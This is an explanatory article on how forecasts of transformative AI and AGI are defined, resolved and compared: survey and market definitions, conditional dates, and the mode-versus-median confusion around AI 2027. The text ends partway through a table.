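# How forecasts of timelines to transformative AI have been defined and compared

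## What is a timeline forecast?

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone. People in the field usually call these forecasts "timelines", which Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) as how long they expect to wait for "various transformational milestones in AI". The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Other forecasters predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

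A ministry or a laboratory planning its research has reason to act differently if it expects AGI in three years rather than thirty. The published dates are not much help at first sight, since they range from next year to the next century. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (language models drafted most of the text and RAND staff checked it). They found that forecasts from every method had moved from mid-century towards the near term over about five years, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

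### A probability for every date

A careful timeline forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by each date, although headlines usually give only a single year. If T is the unknown date of the event, the probability that it happens on or before date t is called the cumulative probability, written F(t) = P(T ≤ t). F(t) can't decrease as t moves later, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040.

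Here is an invented example, as a forecaster might give it at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 22% |
| 2033 | 38% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2042 | 66% |
| 2050 | 78% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The 10% date in this table is 2028, which means the forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the event will have happened by then. The 50% date, or median, is 2036, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by the end of that year as after it. The 90% date is 2070. Each of these dates is a percentile, the first date at which the cumulative probability reaches the given percentage. Forecasters often report the span from the 10% date to the 90% date as an 80% interval, which here covers 42 years.

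Subtracting the probability for an earlier date from the probability for a later one gives the chance that the event happens between them. For example, the chance that it happens in the years 2031 to 2036 is 50% minus 22%, or 28%. The remaining 10% at the bottom of the table covers every date after 2070 and the possibility that the event never happens.

In the table, the 10% date is eight years before the median, while the 90% date is 34 years after it. Real timeline forecasts tend to be lopsided in this way because a future event can't happen before today but can happen much later than expected. The distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval that runs from three years away to a hundred. A forecast isn't proved wrong if its median date passes without the event, since our invented forecaster,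 for example, gives even odds that it won't have happened by the end of 2036.

In a survey, "median" can mean the date by which one respondent sees a 50% chance of transformative AI, or the middle answer across all respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The published 50% date is the median of the respondents' own 50% dates, so it doesn't show how unsure each expert was or how much the experts disagreed.

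In the largest series of surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, so any published survey curve partly reflects the analysts' choices.

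### Where the forecasts come from

Most published timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, from trained forecasters and prediction platforms, or from quantitative models. Company leaders also give dates. They know the most about their unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise.

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. Its 2023 round drew 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Researchers like these know how the systems work and where they fail, and a sample that large shows the range of opinion in the field as well as the typical view. But forecasting is a different skill from research. As the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a person can publish good papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without having a particular sense of how fast the whole field is moving. People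 who expect little of AI may also be less likely to make a career of it, which would tilt the sample towards optimism about the technology. Survey results also go out of date, and people were still quoting the October 2023 answers in 2026.

Trained forecasters have the forecasting skill that researchers lack. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone, score them and publish a combined forecast, while on prediction markets people bet on outcomes. On short-term questions with clear answers, good forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Platform forecasts also change within days of news.

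It is hard to know whether that skill carries over to questions about AGI, because forecasters learn from questions that close within months. Many superforecasters know little about AI, which may make their dates too late, while the people who answer AI questions on Metaculus seem unusually keen on the subject, which may make theirs too early. Markets on distant events have the further problem of tying up bettors' money until the event happens. Sarma and colleagues add that a platform has to set a rule for settling the question, and that any rule clear enough to apply will be narrower than what most people mean by AGI. They suspect that this makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

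Some projects collect forecasts from both experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make precise forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer identically worded questions, so readers can compare the groups.

Quantitative models project a measurable quantity forward. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to forecast when developers could afford a comparable amount for training an AI. Its median forecast was about 2050. However, estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades.

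Several newer models start from the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated from recent data that the current doubling time was four months or a little more. Doubling every four months produces eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold for doubling every seven months.

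A modeller then has to choose how long the horizon must become before the milestone counts as reached, and no measurement settles that choice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they do not know what horizon would match an AI able to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Although the date a model produces can look more scientific than it is, models are attractive because such assumptions are written down, so a critic can change one and see how the date changes.

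No one in any of these groups has a track record on AGI. Forecasters build a track record by making many forecasts and checking them against what happened, which isn't yet possible for AGI.

### Language models and the revisions after 2022

Much of the movement in the dates has to do with large language models. Modern AI systems learn from data. Developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. This process is called training (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A large language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Doing this well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument, which the model picks up during training. Further training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions.

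OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program built on a large language model, in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Most earlier AI products did one thing, such as translating text or recommending films. ChatGPT could write an essay, explain a contract and produce working computer code without a separate program for each task. Researchers had already noticed that language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power and data. ChatGPT made this pattern hard to ignore because it suggested that companies could keep making models more capable by spending more money.

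In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs around 2027. A year later they expected it around 2025, and 80,000 Hours thought AI might already be able to do it. The expected wait for human-level performance also fell by one to five decades between the surveys, depending on how the question was worded. The surveys did not establish that ChatGPT caused these changes, but it is hard to think of another event in those fourteen months that could have.

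Developers later found that they could get much better results from a model after its initial training, for example by letting it work through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to such techniques, especially in mathematics, software and science. Companies also turned language models into agents, which use a computer and carry out long tasks with little help. Forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. Over the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved two years later. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, after testers had measured a new batch of models.

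Anyone reading an old forecast needs to know the state of AI in late 2026. An AI system appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, one of seven mathematical questions that carry a million-dollar reward, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September. In May METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. AI systems now match or beat the top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI has also begun to speed up its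 own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Large effects on employment and national output have yet to appear.

### Two forecasts from 2026

Informed people have not converged on a date, and in 2026 two groups that follow the subject closely gave dates 23 years apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that in the spring the expert panel's median for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to take over AI research entirely would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

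The two groups may be forecasting different events. AI that can run a research laboratory without people might exist well before AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen other things people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including human extinction.

The two forecasters may also be reporting different quantities. The panel's 2050 is a median under one condition, while the 2027 claim is about what will probably happen within a single year under a different condition. Readers cannot compare dates from two distributions until both forecasters have said which percentile they mean and what they are assuming.

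Or they may disagree about how fast AI will improve. Some of that disagreement could arise because the panel answered months before METR published its findings about Anthropic. But Mowshowitz had read those findings and was writing about the same milestone as Lifland and colleagues, and he still put the chance of reaching it in 2027 at somewhat under half.

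## Which event is being forecast?

The two groups whose 2026 forecasts were 23 years apart were forecasting different events. Forecasters use at least nine such events, several of which are called AGI. Changing the event can move the forecast date by decades, and so can describing the same event in different words.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was planning to prioritize AI risk and wanted a term for AI that would greatly change the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

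Because this left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet by any of three routes:

- It could do everything human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
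- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might set off a transition while lacking many human abilities. On this view, AGI would probably be transformative too, but some transformative AI would not be AGI. The short definition doesn't make clear whether forecasters should date the first appearance of the system or the upheaval that follows, and people living through the upheaval might take decades to agree on its size.

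Others use "transformative" for much smaller changes, and Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant changes of "extremely large magnitude", as distinct from a "4th industrial revolution". People were judging AI by its economic role before the term existed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces this practice to Herbert Simon, who in 1965 imagined machines that could fill any human function in an organisation and discussed them in purely economic terms.

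### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts defines the event it asks researchers to forecast by machines' ability and cost, not by the consequences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. They must also "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if no one has bought it. Finally, they must assume that science continues without major disruption.

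Other respondents forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The exception for jurors and the instruction about feasibility also apply here.

Müller and Bostrom had earlier used the name HLMI for an easier milestone, which covers most jobs rather than every task and sets no condition on cost. Their median of 2040 to 2050 is close to the 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but a machine could meet the older definition while falling well short of the newer one. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition again for a 2019 survey, which is one reason AI Impacts warned in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) against comparing much of their data directly with its own.

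### AGI as a set of tests or a professional standard

The prediction platform Metaculus has two AGI questions, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. The text of the weaker question, from January 2020, appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies the stronger question.

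| Kind of test | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret | At least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average |
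| Mathematics or programming | As good as the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

Both questions require a unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement is meant to stop a developer from combining separate programs, one for each test.

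With a list like this, the date depends on whichever test AI passes last. AI can already solve research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but the stronger question remains unsettled if no system can assemble the model car.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, instead defines AGI by comparison with human workers. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise if professionals get better with AI's help.

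HLMI is in most respects harder to achieve than the LEAP experts' AGI, since it includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Readers therefore can't rank forecasts from different groups by asking which event sounds harder. The dates don't show that either group was inconsistent, because the samples, years and conditions all differ.

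### AI that replaces its own developers

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues forecast events inside AI companies. A leading AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) if it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

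The AC and SAR definitions depend on whether a company would rather keep its human staff or its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, since it can keep both, so an observer has to estimate what the company would do. But the definitions avoid the problem of the model car, because an AI can be bad at some parts of the job and still be worth more than the whole human team.

The table below runs roughly from events that concern ability alone to those that concern the economy.

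| Target event | Ability | Cost | Adoption | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker AGI | Four tests | Not considered | Not required | Not required |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI | Four tests, one of them physical | Not considered | Not required | Not required |
| TED-AI | Virtually all mental tasks | Not considered | Not required | Not required |
| AC | Coding at a leading AI company | Only as it affects the company's choice | Not required | Not required |
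| SAR | AI research | Only as it affects the company's choice | Not required | Not required |
| HLMI | Every task | Below human cost | Explicitly excluded | Not required |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Below human cost | Explicitly excluded | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation | Up to five times human cost | Must be on sale | Not required |
| Transformative AI, by the jobs route | Most 2016 jobs, or half of wages | About human cost | Not required | Not required |
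| Transformative AI, short definition | Whatever is enough | Not considered | Implied | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution |

Only the event in the last row requires the economy to change. A forecaster could expect every other event in the table by 2030 and still expect fairly ordinary economic statistics that year.

### Why do "all tasks" and "all occupations" get such different dates?

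In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. These dates should be close together, because occupations are made of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

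Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but point out that only the HLMI respondents had to assume no major disruption to science, and only the FAOL respondents first worked through a series of specific occupations. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had offered two more possibilities. Respondents might have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they might have answered the FAOL question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instruction.

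A former AI Impacts employee reviewed the explanations in *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none completely satisfactory. Disruption looks like the weakest explanation. It requires many respondents to have expected a catastrophe that holds AI back for decades, and the essay's author doubts they thought one so likely. It also requires them to have read the wording very closely, since the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't mention disruption.

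The survey's other answers count against the more natural suggestion, physical work. The FAOL group also gave dates for four particular occupations, and it expected AI researchers to be automated later than any of the survey's 39 individual tasks. The last of those tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem, had a 50% date 27 years away, or about 2050. So one group of researchers expected machines to do every task by 2047, while another expected their own desk job to be automated only after 2050. When respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77.

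If respondents to the FAOL question were thinking about adoption, they must expect employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines become better and cheaper. Some may well believe that, but they would have had to ignore an instruction that was in both questions and that the HLMI group followed.

The essay suggests that the word "task" may be the source of the trouble. People may picture something short and well specified, such as folding laundry, whereas a job also includes broad responsibilities that no one has written down. This would explain the late date for AI researchers. The examples may have made the difference larger, because people who had just considered a few fairly easy tasks could have taken them as typical. AI Impacts could test this by checking whether respondents who happened to receive harder examples gave later dates for HLMI. It could also ask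 the same people both questions.

A commenter on the essay suggested another explanation, that respondents are reluctant to forecast full automation because it would include every managerial and political decision and so amount to an AI takeover. But HLMI also covers every task, so it should provoke the same reluctance.

The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks, because half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead. For them, anything after about 2073 comes from extending a fitted curve, which has to reach 100% eventually even if the respondent thinks full automation may never happen. The essay accepts "maybe never" as a reading of 2116. Adamczewski combined the two questions into one forecast with a 50% date of 2073, but this is a compromise between two sets of answers, and AI Impacts asked no one about an event between HLMI and FAOL.

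Most people who cite the survey mention only the 2047 forecast, but the survey's results support about equally well the claim that researchers expect human-level AI in the 22nd century.

Other forecasters' dates also depend on the definition. In late October 2025, the Metaculus estimate was October 2027 for the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2033 for the stronger one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. By early December 2026, the estimate for the stronger question was April 2030.

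*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a larger gap between two forecasts by superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They gave a 50% chance that advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a list of tests, would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that has a comparably profound effect, would exist by 2070. The second event is more demanding, so wording doesn't fully explain the gap, but either figure could appear in a headline about "superforecasters' AGI timelines".

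### Who decides that it has happened?

Even a clear definition needs rules for deciding when the event has occurred. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria, and a question resolves when someone applies them and records an answer.

The Metaculus questions still depend partly on opinion, although a list of tests seems to leave the least room for it. The weaker question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, who have an obvious interest in making one. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The stronger question can resolve on a demonstration, a developer's statement or a vote by a similar committee, whichever comes first.

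The other risk with tests is that a system passes them all and still doesn't seem to be AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the stronger question would prove too weak, but it had only seven traders, so that figure is very weak evidence. The market's resolution rule is more interesting because it depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes AGI.

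The XPT organisers went further and used an outside judge for one question, whether "Nick Bostrom affirms AGI". Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would do so by 2030. A thoughtful judge can reject a system that has merely learned the tests, but the forecaster then has to predict Bostrom's behaviour as well as the technology. He might set an unusually high standard or take years to say anything, so a low probability of his affirming AGI doesn't directly imply a low probability of AGI.

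LEAP's AGI question resolves if more than 50% of panellists agree that AGI exists, which makes the result less dependent on one person's standards. It is still a forecast of opinion, and the panellists may not all apply the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a second definition in a footnote to its results, which requires AGI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and it has no limit on cost.

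Forecasts about a panel's opinion are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism, as a reader noted in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share differs from a probability because someone could be certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so also be certain that most of the panel won't.

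Some predictions have no rule for deciding whether they came true. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* (2026), an annual review by a venture capital firm, came out on 8 October with nine predictions for the following year. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents, and anyone will be able to check whether that happened. Another, on the page State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." It has no definition of AGI, no test and no judge, and it doesn't specify whether someone has to build AGI, release it or only announce it.

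The report's own team will grade the prediction in 2027, and it has been unsure how to grade one before. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives. A year later it marked that prediction as partly right, adding that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

Some critics conclude that forecasting AGI is pointless because no one can say exactly what it is. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that definitions of transformative AI are too broad for forecasting. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that a vague threshold can still be crossed. No one can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old is clearly an adult. A forecaster can likewise sensibly ask how likely it is that AI will be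 clearly past the threshold by 2040.

Ord's reply works well when different definitions give dates that are close together compared with the forecaster's uncertainty. The two Metaculus questions define AGI differently, and their dates were less than six years apart in October 2025. That gap hardly matters if a forecaster's 80% interval is as wide as the one in Forethought's distribution, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects AGI within five years. The choice of definition could then decide whether the forecast comes true, especially if the forecast is as near and specific as "AGI 2027".

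Another difficulty is that AI doesn't improve more or less along one line, as people do when they grow up. A system might do original mathematics better than any person and still fail at physical assembly, or do a job superbly at a hundred times the cost of a human worker. Two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. The reply therefore supports forecasts of when AI will be past every reasonable version of the threshold, but gives less support to comparisons between two forecasters whose dates are a few years apart, unless both have named the same version.

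Karnofsky seems to have accepted something like this. Karnofsky called the detailed definition of transformative AI "far from precise" and offered it partly to help readers imagine how they would judge for themselves whether the event had happened.

### From ability to economic effect

Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, will arrive by 2032. One expects mass unemployment by 2035, while the other expects firms to spend thirty years working out how to use the new systems. The definition is consistent with both views because it requires only that the system be on sale at a tolerable price. Firms would still have to reorganise their work around it, and they might face legal limits or customers who prefer to deal with people.

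Informed people disagree about how quickly AI will affect society. The Carnegie Endowment sorts participants in the debate about AI and jobs into camps. The "patient", such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to change work gradually over several decades or longer, while the "alarmed", such as Anton Korinek and Dario Amodei, expect a large, rapid effect that is bad for workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a related disagreement about whether better scores on AI benchmarks will lead to broader effects on society. This is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

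In other cases, people disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength in both groups. So the two groups seem to differ more over AI's future abilities than over what those abilities would mean for jobs. However, the survey compared one company's employees with the public, and it doesn't settle the argument between economists and forecasters about how quickly AI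 will be adopted.

The size of the possible effects varies widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how automating mental work might affect the US economy by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, which would double the economy in about five years, and nearly one in five people in mental work is unemployed.

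Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's mental work in 2030, far less than HLMI or LEAP's AGI would require. The economy could therefore be transformed before AGI arrives, or decades after. The LEAP experts appear to take the first possibility seriously. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, while their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039.

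How urgent a given AGI date is also depends on what a person is worried about. Someone worried about unemployment can reasonably count slow adoption as extra time to prepare. Slow adoption is much less reassuring to someone worried about AI taking over AI research, because that requires only one company to adopt the system, and the company that built it would probably adopt it first.

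## Which number does a forecaster mean?

Two forecasters can agree on how likely the same event is to happen by any given date and still give dates for it that are almost eight years apart. This is because a forecast is a probability distribution, and there are several reasonable ways to choose a single date from it.

### One belief, five dates

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks the wait for AGI follows a log-normal distribution, so the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The distribution of the wait itself is lopsided, as is typical of timeline forecasts. Two numbers fix it: the median, here 6 years, and sigma, which sets the spread, here 1. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.2 years (6 ÷ e, where e is about 2.72) and 16.3 years (6 × e).

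| Number | Calculation | Wait in years | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 6 × e^(−1.28) | 1.7 | Late 2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 6 × e^(−1) | 2.2 | Early 2029 | 16% |
| Median | 6 | 6.0 | End of 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 6 × e^(0.5) | 9.9 | Late 2036 | 69% |
| 90% date | 6 × e^(1.28) | 21.6 | Mid-2048 | 90% |

The mode is the peak of the curve, when AGI is most likely to arrive. It comes early because the curve rises quickly and then falls slowly, and this forecaster still sees an 84% chance that AGI will arrive after the mode. The most likely calendar year, 2029, has only an 11% chance. The years on either side have about a 10% chance each, so a small change in the forecaster's view could move the mode by a year and barely change the rest of the forecast.

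The mean is the average wait, with each possible wait weighted by its probability. Very long waits can have a large effect on it even if they are unlikely. Moving 1% of the probability to a wait of a thousand years would add about ten years to the mean and hardly change the median.

Now suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives and scales the probability of its arriving by any given date down to 90% of what it was. The mean no longer exists, because a set of waits has no average if some of them never end. The median still exists, but it moves later, to the point where the original curve reaches 50/90, or 55.6%, which is after about 6.9 years. The 80% date moves much more, from 14 years to 20, and there is no longer a 90% date, because the cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it.

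A median is a good number to report because it exists for anyone who thinks the event is more likely than not to happen eventually, and doubts about the distant future don't change it much. But a median alone doesn't show those doubts, which is a good reason to give a later percentile as well.

### Why was it called *AI 2027*?

The year in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a mode. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and an "intelligence explosion" follows, as AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Within about a year, they are far better than the best humans at every mental task. When the story came out in April 2025, its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

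In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland explained why the team chose 2027. It was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting and because 2027 was still roughly everyone's mode, meaning one of the years they thought most likely or close to it.

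*Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, warned in its subtitle that it might be 2028. But Alexander's summary began with "we think" and put human-level AI in mid-2027, which most readers would take as a central forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

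A forecaster can reasonably use the mode in a story, because a story has to follow one path. A warning about a year in which transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving is also useful, even if it is more likely to arrive later. But in a lopsided distribution the mode is nearly always earlier than the median, so readers who mistake the mode for the median will all think the forecast is earlier than it is. If the year passes without transformative AI, they are also likely to conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

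A writer who always chose the most likely next event would produce a story that was much too calm to be likely. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, but there is about a two in three chance that it will happen at least once in three years. The authors tried to avoid making their story too calm, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

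### From 2027 to 2034

In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, with later dates than the model behind the scenario. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) included a line about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the end of humanity. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, which pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. Such reports could easily leave readers believing that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast back by seven years.

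The group responded later that month with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and other outlets. Some had implied that the authors were once confident in the 2027 date. Several had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of the new model. They had also treated that output as Kokotajlo's opinion, when the website was showing results for the settings of Lifland, who generally expects later dates. The 2034 date was also for superintelligence, which both men expect after AGI.

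The model's output was the date the group gets by setting every input to its own median and running the model once. This can differ a good deal from the ordinary median, which comes from many runs with varied inputs. Suppose AGI needs two advances, and the wait for each has the distribution in the table above. With both waits set to their medians, AGI arrives in 6 years. But if the waits are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both advances have happened by then, and the median for AGI is more than 10 years.

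The clarification also gave both authors' medians for the same milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | Two and a half years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | Three and a half years later |

The authors had moved their dates, but by at most about half as much as the headlines suggested. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog described the shift for automated coding as 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that his own was "more like from 2027 to 2029". By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which undid more than half of Kokotajlo's delay within three months.

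The authors accepted part of the blame, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They said in the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that they had written to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors.

### Forecasts with an "if"

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is also easy to misquote, because it is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

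These dates leave out every future in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never. To put those futures back, multiply each conditional probability by the chance that the condition holds:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI by year t, if it comes before 2100) × P(AGI before 2100)

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
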